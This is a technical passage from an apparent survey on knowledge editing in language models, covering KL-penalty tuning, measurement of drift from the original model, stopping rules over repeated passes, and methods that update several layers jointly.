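
This experiment fine-tuned whole models, whereas an edit changes a few matrices over perhaps a few dozen steps, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally large there. Still, most of the difference in drift arose early in training, and an edit consists almost entirely of early steps. The half-size steps in the example also reached a smaller gap with less change to the weights, but they did so by dividing the change better between the two layers.

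*Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025), which edits by fine-tuning, concludes that the best learning rate depends on which score matters most for the application, so a low rate is not always best.

### Changing the penalty can help more than changing its weight

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) is the closest published work to a joint sweep. It varied the number of steps, the learning rate and the KL weight of ROME on GPT-J, and measured the trade-off between edit success and specificity. ROME changes one layer once, so the experiment did not involve passes over several layers.

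Adding another penalty gave a better trade-off than adjusting any of the three settings. ROME's single-prompt KL term did not prevent attention heads in the edited model from focusing too strongly on the subject's name. Accuracy on questions about other facts concerning the edited subject fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. Penalising heads whose attention to the subject exceeded the original model's maximum raised this accuracy to 27.8%, while generalisation fell by 3.2 points and efficacy barely dropped. Before trying many values for the KL weight, it therefore makes sense to check whether the penalty covers the prompts that the edit is likely to harm.

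An extra penalty needs its own weight, which may not carry over between models. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) adds to MEMIT a penalty computed over the layers above the edit. The weight selected by search was 0.1 for Mistral, 0.04 for Llama 3 and 0.0002 for GPT-J, a 500-fold range. Larger weights tended to lower edit success but improve general ability. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the target state, which concentrates the change in fewer dimensions.

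### One KL weight for easy and hard edits

Even within one model, edits differ in how much of a requested change the weights can deliver, so *MetaKE* argues that a single KL weight cannot suit all of them. In the target search, a larger KL weight ω shortens the requested change, which has a length of about aᵢ/ω for fact i. By the single-layer shortfall formula, the weight update then delivers only a share β = ρ/(1 + ρ) of that change, where ρ measures how easily the layer can be edited at that key.

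Across 500 requests, the 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th percentile on zsRE, and four to five times on CounterFact. If a typical zsRE edit received half of its requested change and the spread were symmetrical, edits at these two percentiles would receive about seven eighths and one eighth of theirs.

Suppose an edit succeeds only if the delivered change has at least length m, and causes trouble if the undelivered part is longer than τ. The requested length must then satisfy

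m/β ≤ length ≤ τ/(1 − β)

and no length works if β is below m/(m + τ). From this, *MetaKE* concludes that a shared KL weight can shrink the request too much where ρ is high and too little where ρ is low.

The inequality supports only part of that conclusion. With m = 1 and τ = 1.5, an edit with β = 0.5 needs a length between 2 and 3, while one with β = 0.8 can have any length between 1.25 and 7.5, which includes the whole first range. If m and τ are the same for all edits, a length that works for a hard edit also works for every easier one, although the easier one could succeed with a shorter length. At β = 0.3, no length works, so adjusting the KL weight could not make that edit succeed. The case for individual KL weights therefore depends on facts also differing in aᵢ, m or τ. That is plausible, but the measured spread in ρ does not establish it.

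*MetaKE* simulates the weight update at the last edited layer while it refines the target, so that the target search accounts for the shortfall. The simulation uses this one layer to approximate the whole edit. In a test on 100 edits, the resulting gradient pointed in broadly the same direction as the true gradient in 96 cases, and a step along it reduced the loss 85% as much as a step along the true gradient.

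*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight update instead. Its method, GEDIT, measures how hard an edit is by the ratio kᵀC⁻¹k / λ, which sets the delivered share in the single-layer formula. It lowers λ for hard edits and raises it for easy ones. This is compatible with *MetaKE*'s advice to restrain requests that the layer delivers poorly, because the two methods adjust different quantities. Following both means loosening the penalty in the weight update, instead of requesting a longer change, when a layer delivers little of what was requested.

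For a single fact, the formula gives the λ needed for any desired share s:

λ = kᵀC⁻¹k · (1 − s)/s

All facts in a batch share one solve, so the equivalent of adaptive strength is to give hard facts more weight in the edit loss. GEDIT outperformed its competitors over 10,000 sequential edits with batches of 1, 20 and 200, but it also blocks changes along the main directions of ordinary keys, so those results don't show how much adaptive strength contributed.

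Extra passes are a slow substitute for tuning these settings. With a moving reference, if each visit to the layer closes one eighth of an edit's remaining gap, about half of the original gap would still be left after five visits.

### A wide plateau and a sudden collapse

In their work on FisherEdit, Yang and colleagues also varied the penalty λ that AlphaEdit places on the squared size of its weight change. They applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The experiment shows that a penalty can seem unimportant over a wide range of values and then become critical, although λ is not a KL weight.

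The average of efficacy, generalisation and specificity varied by 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B between λ = 1, AlphaEdit's published value, and λ = 10⁻³. On Llama, the updates stayed bounded throughout this range. At 10⁻⁴ their size spiked sharply but temporarily, and at 10⁻⁵ it grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued.

If the sweep had stopped at 10⁻³, the weakest penalty would have looked best on Llama and Olmo, even though it was one step from instability. There was little sign of this in the scores, so it is safer to track the size of the updates as well and to choose a value well inside the stable range. Extra passes could narrow that range, because each one adds another update.

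FisherEdit replaces AlphaEdit's uniform penalty with one that weights each change by its Fisher value, estimated from 1,000 exam questions. This approximates a KL penalty and keeps a closed-form solution, so the weight update needs no learning rate. On Llama-3-8B, specificity was 75.7%, compared with 72.2% under equal weighting, and efficacy was 99.9% with both.

The ranking of the Fisher values also changes little as the model is edited. After 1,000 edits, it still correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with the original ranking, and updating the values after every batch brought no benefit. An editor could therefore probably reuse them over several passes. However, FisherEdit penalises only the new change in each batch, so its reference moves from batch to batch. To keep the reference fixed, an editor that makes several passes would have to penalise the total change.

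### A limit on drift instead of a penalty

A penalty weight sets an exchange rate between edit success and drift, and the amount of drift becomes known only after the run. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, set the limit directly:

minimise the edit loss, subject to a change in capability loss of at most ε

Capability loss is the model's loss on a reference dataset that represents the abilities to preserve. They avoid a penalty because it usually needs considerable tuning and because the reference data may far outnumber the edits, which means every gradient step takes a lot of computation.

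CrispEdit approximates the limit by estimating which directions in weight space affect capability loss most and removing them from each gradient step. A threshold γ determines how many it removes. CrispEdit needs to compute the estimate only once. After that, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one GPU. Capabilities fell by less than 1% on average.

This removes the penalty weight, but the editor still has to choose γ. The projection also restricts only the direction of movement, not the distance. The remaining directions have low but nonzero curvature, so moving twice as far along them raises capability loss about fourfold. A long run at a high learning rate could still exceed ε.

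In block coordinate descent, the editor can measure KL divergence after each pass and adjust the KL weight for the next one. If the divergence is above the chosen limit, the editor can raise the weight, and if it is well below, the editor can reduce the weight. This works only with a fixed reference, because a higher weight cannot undo earlier drift if the reference moves.

### Rescaling a finished edit

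Multiplying a finished weight change by a factor α is the adjustment that takes the least compute, because it needs no new optimisation. Chen and colleagues tried this with AlphaEdit and found that raising α improved efficacy and generalisation but reduced specificity. The composite score peaked at 86.89 with α = 0.9.

In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that the best value was slightly above 1 in most of their settings. They edited 700 facts in 12 languages in a single batch, using MEMIT and AlphaEdit on two models, and merged the updates for the languages.

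The scoring may explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues took the plain average of four accuracies, three of which improve with a stronger edit, and they measured specificity on unrelated questions, which an edit seldom harms. A composite score based on neighbouring facts penalises a large update more. Merging languages may also weaken the edit, so that a larger scale helps more. Neither result is a good default, but both suggest testing scales from about 0.8 to 1.2.

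Rescaling can also show whether extra passes help. In the two-number example, a second full-size pass with a moving reference has exactly the same effect as multiplying the first pass's changes by 1.168, and repeating passes indefinitely is equivalent to multiplying them by 1.202. In a real model, a second pass can do more because it collects new keys and measures the gap again. But if it does no better than the first pass rescaled to the same efficacy, a larger first update would have worked just as well.

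### A tuning order and a small grid

No published experiment varies passes, learning rate and KL weight together in an edit that updates layers one at a time. The procedure below is therefore inferred from the results and examples above.

1. Use the original model as the KL reference, so that adding passes does not weaken the penalty.
2. Turn the penalty off and make one pass on a few dozen facts. Find the highest learning rate at which the edit loss falls steadily, and start from about a quarter of it.
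3. Note the KL divergence at the end of that pass. Choose a KL weight that would make the penalty there about a tenth of the initial edit loss.
4. Repeat the stability check with the highest KL weight in the grid, because the penalty adds curvature.
5. Compare different numbers of passes with the total number of steps per layer held constant.
6. Try rescaling last, on the two or three best runs.

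For Adam steps on the down-projection matrices, the grid might look like this:

| Passes | Steps per visit | Learning rate | Most that one weight can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.005 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.005 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.005 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.005 |

Each of the four rows is run with three KL weights: zero, the value from step 3, and four times that value. This takes twelve runs. The learning rates come from single-layer methods, and the result of step 2 should replace them if the two disagree. Early stopping should be off because it would give the runs different numbers of steps. Saving the weights after every pass makes it possible to return to an earlier pass if the model collapses, as Llama-2 did with MEMIT.

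Comparing rows with the same learning rate shows whether returning to the layers helps, and comparing rows with the same number of passes shows the effect of smaller steps. If the best row changes with the KL weight, the settings interact, and a finer search should vary them together. Two runs will rarely match on any score, so it helps to rescale one until its specificity matches the other's, then compare efficacy and generalisation. Chen and colleagues did this in one comparison, using a scale of 1.2 to bring two methods to specificities of 77.6% and 77.9%.

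Closed-form updates have no steps or learning rate, so the grid is smaller. The scale of each update replaces the learning rate, and λ replaces the KL weight. Testing one and three passes, full-size and half-size updates, and λ at a quarter, one and four times its usual value gives twelve combinations. These take only six runs if the weights are saved after the first pass of each three-pass run, since the saved weights provide the one-pass results.

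## Measuring drift and deciding when to stop

Edit success and drift level off after different numbers of passes, so an editor should run the same held-out prompts through the model after every pass. The usual measures of drift are KL divergence from the original model, perplexity on a fixed set of texts, specificity, and tests of general ability, and they often give conflicting results.

### KL divergence from the original model

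At one position in a text, let p₀(v) be the probability that the original model gives to v as the next token, and p(v) the probability after the edit. The divergence is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σᵥ p₀(v) log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

If the original model gives one token 90% and the edited model gives it 45%, with the other tokens keeping their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.45. Drift on a set of texts is this divergence averaged over positions. The original predictions never change, so the editor can store them once and then needs to run only the edited model, once per pass. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, storing the predictions for 5,000 positions takes about 1.3 gigabytes.

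KL divergence detects changes that specificity misses. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts into five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, with a range of preservation weights λ. The last column gives the share of prompts outside the edit whose most likely next token stayed the same.

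| λ | Specificity | KL divergence | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

Specificity only compares two answers. At the usual λ, it had fallen by less than two points, but the model's top answer had changed on almost a quarter of the prompts.

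On zsRE, the specificity score can rise as the model drifts. PMET raised it from 38.6% to 47.8%, although the top token stayed the same on only 13.1% of prompts. Some of that change may be harmless, because an edited model that starts every reply with the answer will match more reference answers even though its first tokens differ from the original model's. KL divergence does not distinguish changes in phrasing from changes in fact.

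Similar KL values can also correspond to different amounts of top-token change on different prompts. On CounterFact, 77% of top tokens were unchanged at a KL divergence of 0.43, compared with 56% on zsRE at 0.45. It therefore helps to report both KL divergence and the share of top tokens unchanged, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does for 200 edit requests from each dataset.

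### What an average KL hides

Liu and colleagues measured KL only at the last token of each prompt. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, measured it at several kinds of position after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, also called KLOD, fine-tunes one down-projection matrix. It stops rewarding the new answer once that answer's probability reaches 85%, and it penalises other departures from the original model's predictions. KLOD trains on all 3,000 facts together in shuffled batches, although the paper calls the setting sequential editing.

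The model predicts the prompt's next token at prompt positions and the answer at answer positions. For edited prompts, Jeong and colleagues also computed a non-target KL, which leaves out the new answer's token and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. The table compares KLOD with AlphaEdit, UltraEdit and LocFT-BF. UltraEdit computes its update in one step of linear algebra, and LocFT-BF fine-tunes the same matrix as KLOD using the ordinary log-likelihood loss.

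| Method | Edited prompts, answer | Edited prompts, non-target | Unrelated prompts, prompt | Unrelated prompts, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 4.94 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| UltraEdit | 4.96 | 4.65 | 3.22 | 4.52 |
| AlphaEdit | 8.42 | 5.60 | 3.54 | 4.81 |
| LocFT-BF | 15.94 | 8.97 | 2.48 | 10.14 |

KLOD and UltraEdit have nearly the same divergence at the edited answers, for opposite reasons. The original model gives the new answer almost no probability, so the divergence splits into two parts:

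KL ≈ −log(1 − p(new answer)) + non-target KL

The first part is about 4.8 for KLOD, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the new answer. For UltraEdit it is about 0.3, or 27%. These probabilities are consistent with their efficacy scores of 99.7% and 35.9%. Nearly all of KLOD's divergence there comes from the edit itself, whereas UltraEdit's is almost entirely drift. A drift measure should therefore leave out the answers to edited prompts.

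On unrelated prompts, measured drift also depends on the positions used. KLOD's divergence was just 0.14 at prompt positions, but at answer positions its top prediction matched the original model's only 44.8% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, UltraEdit drifted less than KLOD at prompt positions (0.19 against 0.26) but more at answer positions (2.99 against 1.54).

Only about a fifth of the predictions that KLOD changed on unrelated prompts switched to a token from the new answer. A specificity score that is based on how often the new answer appears where it shouldn't can easily miss the other changes.

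An average over prompts can also hide a few badly damaged ones. On edited prompts and their paraphrases, KLOD's non-target KL had a mean of 0.36, a median of 0.17 and a 99th percentile of 3.12, so the worst 1% drifted at least 18 times as much as the median. With LocFT-BF, the 99th percentile was only twice the median, but the median was 8.37. Recording both the median and the 99th percentile helps distinguish isolated damage from general damage. Estimating the 99th percentile takes at least 1,000 prompts, since with 200 it depends on two or three of them.

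### Perplexity and general-ability tests

For a fixed text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the text, so it misses changes in the probabilities of the other possible tokens, and improvements on some texts can cancel declines on others. The 50 short texts that Baghel and colleagues used contain about 1,100 tokens, which is enough to detect a collapse but probably too few to rank two careful edits.

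Averaging scores from general-ability tests, which cover skills such as arithmetic, translation and exam questions, can be misleading. Jeong and colleagues averaged five tests for FT-M, a fine-tuning baseline, on Qwen2.5-7B. The average was 54.8% before editing, 22.7% after 500 edits, 15.3% after 1,000 and 32.4% after 3,000. The final rise is not good evidence of recovery, because efficacy had meanwhile dropped from almost 100% to 0.7%.

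### Damage to the weighing of evidence

An edit can also damage an ability that none of these tests covers. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Atul Anand made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked about 174 facts whose subjects did not appear in the edits. Each question came with a passage that either supported the model's remembered answer or asserted another one. The conflicting passages presented the other answer as a genuine update, as a false claim, or as a false claim with unsupported authority. The model's preference is

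M = log P(other answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

A decision is more confident the further M is from zero. Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The area under the curve of these error rates, AURC, rises when confident decisions become less reliable. LoRA, in the table, trains small low-rank additions to the weights.

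| Run | MMLU (exam questions) | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as an edit | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Much stronger random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| LoRA with cautious settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |

Both edits harmed the model's ability to weigh evidence more than noise that cut its MMLU score by 25 points, so general damage does not explain the effect. In a test with retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard, with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question.

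The unchanged MMLU score is weaker evidence than it looks. All the reported scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. One run with light noise scored 64.5%, above the unedited model. The LoRA edit also tripled perplexity, so it did other damage. MEMIT is more worrying because perplexity rose by only 17% with it.

As described earlier, MEMIT's five layer updates together reduced the spread of M to 0.62 of its original value, while single updates had almost no effect. Anand also left out one update at a time, which brought the spread back to between 0.79 and 0.85, recovering about half of the loss. If the layers' effects added up, these five recoveries would sum to the total loss of 0.38, but they sum to about 1. An editor should therefore measure drift on the complete model at the end of a pass. Leaving out a layer's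 update restores some of the spread but may also undo part of the edit.

### Supplied tokens and free generation

Measures of edit success can also mislead, because the usual scoring code supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens when the model predicts each next one, as Yang and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the edited model starts with "Illinois" in free generation and so gets it wrong. If the scoring code supplies "Massachusetts", the model can easily continue with "Institute of Technology", and most of the tokens count as correct. Liu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-3 predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under this scoring on zsRE questions it had answered wrongly in free generation.

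The overstatement depends on answer length, because a one-token answer has no earlier tokens to supply. In the sample that Jeong and colleagues used, 77.1% of zsRE answers had more than one token, compared with 1.3% of CounterFact answers.

Yang and colleagues tested MEMIT on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions and a task instruction in the prompt. Success was 90.7% when the model was given the correct answer's earlier tokens at each step, and 78.6% when it continued from its own tokens. Cutting the output to the correct answer's length hid even more errors. When a language model judged the answers, success was 70.4% with the cut and 52.9% without it, because edited models often repeated themselves or went on to add false statements.

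Free generation also needs careful scoring, because searching the generated text for the expected answer produces false matches, especially in longer outputs, as Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. One model, asked where Alcide De Gasperi worked, got credit for "Rome" because it eventually named Rome as his birthplace.

The scoring method can also change which approach ranks higher. On CounterFact with GPT-J, when the test compared the probabilities of two answers, MEMIT scored 86.6% and putting the new facts in the prompt scored 79.4%. When the test scored generated text, MEMIT scored 46.2% and the prompt 51.1%. A reasonable procedure is to generate about 20 tokens, have a language model judge the first answer, and check a sample by hand.

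### Comparing runs at equal drift

A stronger edit usually succeeds more often and causes more drift, so comparing methods at one setting can be unfair. At KLOD's main setting on Llama-3, LocFT-BF generalised better than KLOD (55.8% against 47.4%) but preserved only 1.9% of unrelated predictions, against KLOD's 44.8%. When Jeong and colleagues raised KLOD's probability threshold from 85% to almost 100%, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on both measures, with 62.4% generalisation and 19.5% of unrelated predictions preserved.

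It is better to plot success against drift for every saved pass and join the points for each run. The curves then show each run's success at the same drift. Rescaling a one-pass edit by several factors gives a curve to compare with those from runs of several passes.

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to measure drift and compared the best results methods achieved without raising it above 1.15 times its original value. Their edit rescales selected weights so that a model is less likely to obey instructions to lie or to write sexist answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit achieved 82.5% non-sexist answers, against 12.5% for steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states at run time. They chose settings on half of the items and reported final results on the other half. They resampled the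 shared test items 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between methods.

In Baghel and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL stayed within the same limit for four passes and exceeded it on the fifth. On Llama-2, the limit would have ended the run after the first pass, before the second pass destroyed the model.

But limiting perplexity does not by itself protect neighbouring facts, as MEMIT's repeated passes on Llama-3.1 showed. All the sexism edits that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues selected met the perplexity limit, yet they lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

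### A stopping rule with limits on drift

Some stopping rules depend only on edit success. *MobiEdit* (2025) ends an edit once the model gives the new answer with enough confidence. This saves steps on easy facts, but neither this rule nor Baghel and colleagues' perplexity-difference rule can detect damage elsewhere. Stopping early does help preserve general ability, which fell significantly without it in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*.

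Ikram and colleagues put the limit on capability loss into the editing problem itself. An editor can apply the same idea from pass to pass:

1. Set aside held-out prompts before editing. With CounterFact, one paraphrase and five neighbourhood prompts per fact can guide the stopping decision, and the other paraphrase and five neighbours are for the final report. Add unrelated texts and a general-ability test.
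2. After each pass, save the weights. Measure success on the paraphrases by free generation, and measure drift from the original model.
3. Accept the pass only if perplexity is at most 1.15 times the original and the other drift measures are within limits chosen in advance. These should include the median and 99th-percentile KL and the share of neighbouring answers that stay the same.
4. Stop if a pass breaks a limit, if it improves on the best accepted success by less than two points, or if the run reaches its maximum number of passes.
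5. Restore the earliest accepted pass whose success is within two points of the best. If there is none, restore the original weights and try smaller updates.

The two-point margin allows for noise. With 1,000 paraphrases and a success rate near 35%, the standard error of one measurement is about 1.5 points.

MEMIT's run on GPT-2 XL illustrates the rule, with Baghel and colleagues' generalisation score used in place of free generation. The third pass raised generalisation by only 1.6 points, so the rule would stop the run there and restore the model from the second pass. That model scores 2 points lower on generalisation and 1.6 points higher on specificity than the model after four passes, where Baghel and colleagues' own rule stopped.

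If a run slightly exceeds a limit, one more pass may be worthwhile when the reference is fixed, since it may reduce the drift. When the reference is moving, the run should stop at once.

The checks are needed on every run, even with settings that worked before. Anand applied AlphaEdit to the same 1,000 facts in three orders, and the MMLU score ended at 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%, where guessing gives 25%. Edit success stayed at 100% in the two runs that fell to near chance. AlphaEdit's statistics came from fewer text samples than usual, which may have made it less stable.

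## Updating all layers at once instead of in turn

On Llama-3-8B, a single pass leaves about a third of the distance to the target state. One way to close this gap is to run a second pass, and another is to update all the edited layers at once. The editor computes the loss on the model with all its weight changes in place, backpropagates through the whole model, and adjusts every edited layer in each gradient step. Exact Jacobi updates also change all layers at once, but they solve each layer's whole problem from the same old state. Gradient updates take small steps, and each new gradient reflects the combined effect of the previous step.

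### How DOW-KE works

Chen and colleagues built DOW-KE on this principle. Their starting point is that the weight change in MEMIT and AlphaEdit is a product of two matrices:

Δ = R B

R has one column per fact, which holds the output change wanted for that fact. B has one row per fact and determines how strongly the update responds to a given key. For MEMIT, B is K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. The target state affects only R, so DOW-KE drops the target state and replaces R with a matrix A that gradient descent learns directly. The update at layer l is

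Δˡ = P_outˡ Aˡ Bˡ

Here Bˡ controls which inputs trigger the update, Aˡ controls what the update adds to the layer's output, and P_outˡ removes output directions that unrelated knowledge uses. Optimisation changes only Aˡ, which for 100 facts and five layers of Llama-3-8B has about 2 million entries in total, compared with 294 million in the five weight matrices.

To protect other knowledge, Chen and colleagues take the main directions of C, strongest first, until these account for a share τ of its total energy (the sum of its eigenvalues). They build Bˡ so that Bˡk = 0 for any key k in the subspace these directions span, so the update leaves the output for that key unchanged whatever Aˡ becomes. They build P_outˡ by the same rule for outputs. Both projections are part of the update formula, so the optimiser applies them at every gradient step, whereas projecting a finished edit would alter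 it after the optimiser had stopped.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the new answers plus the usual KL penalty on a prompt about the subject. DOW-KE computes both terms on the model with all updates applied, which is the model the user will run.

An update could also lower this loss by acting on tokens before the end of the subject's name, where the model has not yet processed the whole name. DOW-KE therefore blocks the direct gradient from those tokens to Aˡ without changing the forward computation.

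The remaining approximation is that Bˡ stays fixed while changes to the lower layers shift the keys at the higher layers. The loss reflects this shift and Aˡ can partly compensate for it, but the update still responds most strongly to the keys that Bˡ was built for.

### Scores and ablation

Chen and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in 20 batches of 100. The table gives the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

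| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BLUE | DOW-KE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 59.89 | 84.61 | 89.34 | 90.79 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 82.57 | 89.23 | 89.26 | 90.93 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 77.44 | 83.90 | 89.48 | 87.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 26.10 | 57.38 | 57.00 | 60.26 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 55.02 | 53.78 | 54.21 | 61.09 |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 46.53 | 49.34 | 49.96 | 54.44 |

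DOW-KE has the best score in five of the six settings. On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, it leads BLUE because its specificity is higher (78.9% against 75.2%), although its generalisation is slightly lower. On both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, its generated text resembled reference passages about the new facts slightly less than BLUE's did. The scores for the other three methods come from earlier papers.

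Joint optimisation explains only part of the improvement over AlphaEdit. When Chen and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the same rule for choosing protected directions, its specificity on Llama-3-8B rose from the published 67.9% to 77.6%. They then optimised the weights directly and scaled the result by 1.2, which left specificity nearly unchanged at 77.9% but raised generalisation from about 90% to 95.6%. Building the protection into the update formula raised specificity further, to 80.2%, with about the same generalisation. Blocking gradients from early tokens raised generalisation by one point but lowered specificity by 1.4 points.

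The size of the protected subspace matters more than either of these last two changes. Raising τ from 0.4 to 0.7 increased specificity from 71.6% to 84.6% but reduced generalisation from 97.5% to 94.7%. The harmonic mean at τ = 0.7 is 92.6, higher than the main result, so the reported settings were not the best available.

These results show an advantage over editors that make one pass per batch. Chen and colleagues did not compare DOW-KE with editors that make repeated passes, which can also correct their earlier updates. A direct test would update the matrices Aˡ together in one run and in turn in another, with the same loss, Bˡ and number of steps.

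### Protection matters more than simultaneity

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) also optimises several layers together, but it learns the full weight changes and chooses the layers separately for each fact. It scores every layer in one forward run and favours those whose activations depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input, according to HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence. On zsRE it selects three layers and takes 25 Adam steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, with a KL weight of 0.02 and a cap on the size of each layer's change.

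LOKI protects old knowledge by requiring

W Δᵀ = 0

The update can then act only on key directions that the original matrix W maps to zero. Computing these directions requires no reference text. The idea is that training builds W from the keys that occur during training, so ordinary keys should rarely have large components along these directions.

The accompanying theorem proves, under simplifying assumptions, that directions absent from the training keys have no effect on W's output. This does not guarantee protection, which requires the converse, that directions with no effect on W's output are absent from ordinary keys. Measurements partly support the converse. At each of five layers in two models, the subspace with no effect on W's output was closer to AlphaEdit's protected subspace than a random subspace was.

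An ablation on Llama-3-8B separates the effects of protection and layer selection. Each run applied 1,000 zsRE edits one after another. Without layer selection, LOKI updated the same layers as AlphaEdit.

| Protection | Layers chosen for each fact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% | 62% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 78% | 63% | 85% |
| No | Yes | 82% | 79% | 41% |
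| Yes | Yes | 91% | 87% | 87% |

Joint gradient steps with no protection for unrelated answers preserved only a fifth of them. Constraining the update prevented far more of this damage than choosing which layers to edit, although the choice of layers improved generalisation more. With a further regularisation term, LOKI averaged 89% over the three scores, compared with 76% for AlphaEdit.

Ordinary fine-tuning of several layers has also worked poorly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried it, as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but dropped both because of poor performance and damage to general abilities. They instead built their method, LocFT-BF, around a single location in the model. They report no scores for the abandoned runs, so it is unclear how much a constraint or better tuning would have helped.

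### Joint targets with separate weight updates

An editing method can also optimise the targets together and still update the weights in turn. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with JEEP, which edits two separate groups of layers. In LLaMA-7B, these are layers 5 to 10, where the model gathers information about the subject, and layers 22 to 24, where it raises the probability of its answer.

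JEEP jointly optimizes a change to the hidden state at the subject's last token in the lower group of layers and a change to the state at the end of the prompt in the upper group. Both are optimized against the same loss, so each can contribute part of the edit. JEEP caps the lower change at the norm of the original state and the upper change at a quarter of that norm. The upper cap is tighter because small changes near the output have large effects. JEEP then makes one closed-form pass over the lower layers and one over the upper layers.

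The ablation edited 10,000 CounterFact facts in one batch on LLaMA-7B:

| Variant | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint targets, both groups | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% | 85.9 |
| Separate targets, both groups | 98.2% | 83.3% | 72.5% | 83.3 |
| Lower group only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% | 84.1 |
| Upper group only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% | 66.3 |

The variant with separate targets finishes editing the lower group of layers before it computes targets for the upper group, much like a single pass of block coordinate descent with two blocks. Adding the upper group this way improved generalisation but reduced specificity enough to lower the overall score. Joint targets avoided most of that loss. The experiment did not return to the lower group after editing the upper one, so a second pass might also have recovered some of the loss.

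JEEP also needs to update both groups of layers when it computes their targets together. When it updated only the lower group, the score fell to 81.9, below the score for editing that group with targets computed for it alone.

### Adding updates computed separately

Computing a full update for every layer on the original model and then adding them all is far riskier than updating the layers in turn. Golnari and Sanei (2026), in *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?*, tested this as a control for a layer-by-layer method. Their edits reshape hidden states so that words of the same category, such as animals or tools, lie closer together, rather than inserting facts. A second language model or a fixed heuristic proposes a transformation for each layer, and a least-squares solve writes it into the down-projection.

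The layer-by-layer runs recomputed everything on the edited model before moving up to the next layer. The parallel runs analysed, tested and fitted every layer on the original model, then applied all the updates together. The gain is the change in the share of a word's eight nearest neighbours that belong to its own category, measured on unseen words and sentence templates. All figures below are averages over three runs.

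| Model and proposer | Order | Gain (points) | KL divergence | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, language model | In turn | 2.5 | 0.09 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, language model | Parallel | 2.4 | 0.73 | 117% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, language model | In turn | 1.1 | 0.09 | 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, language model | Parallel | 0.8 | 1.19 | 177% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, heuristic | In turn | 2.3 | 0.11 | 8% |
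| Qwen2.5-1.5B, heuristic | Parallel | −9.9 | 5.26 | 15,600% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, heuristic | In turn | 1.3 | 0.12 | 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, heuristic | Parallel | −4.5 | 4.03 | 4,700% |

Each parallel update stayed within its limits on KL divergence and perplexity when tested alone. Combining the updates caused the damage, because each one changed the inputs that the higher layers' updates had been fitted to.

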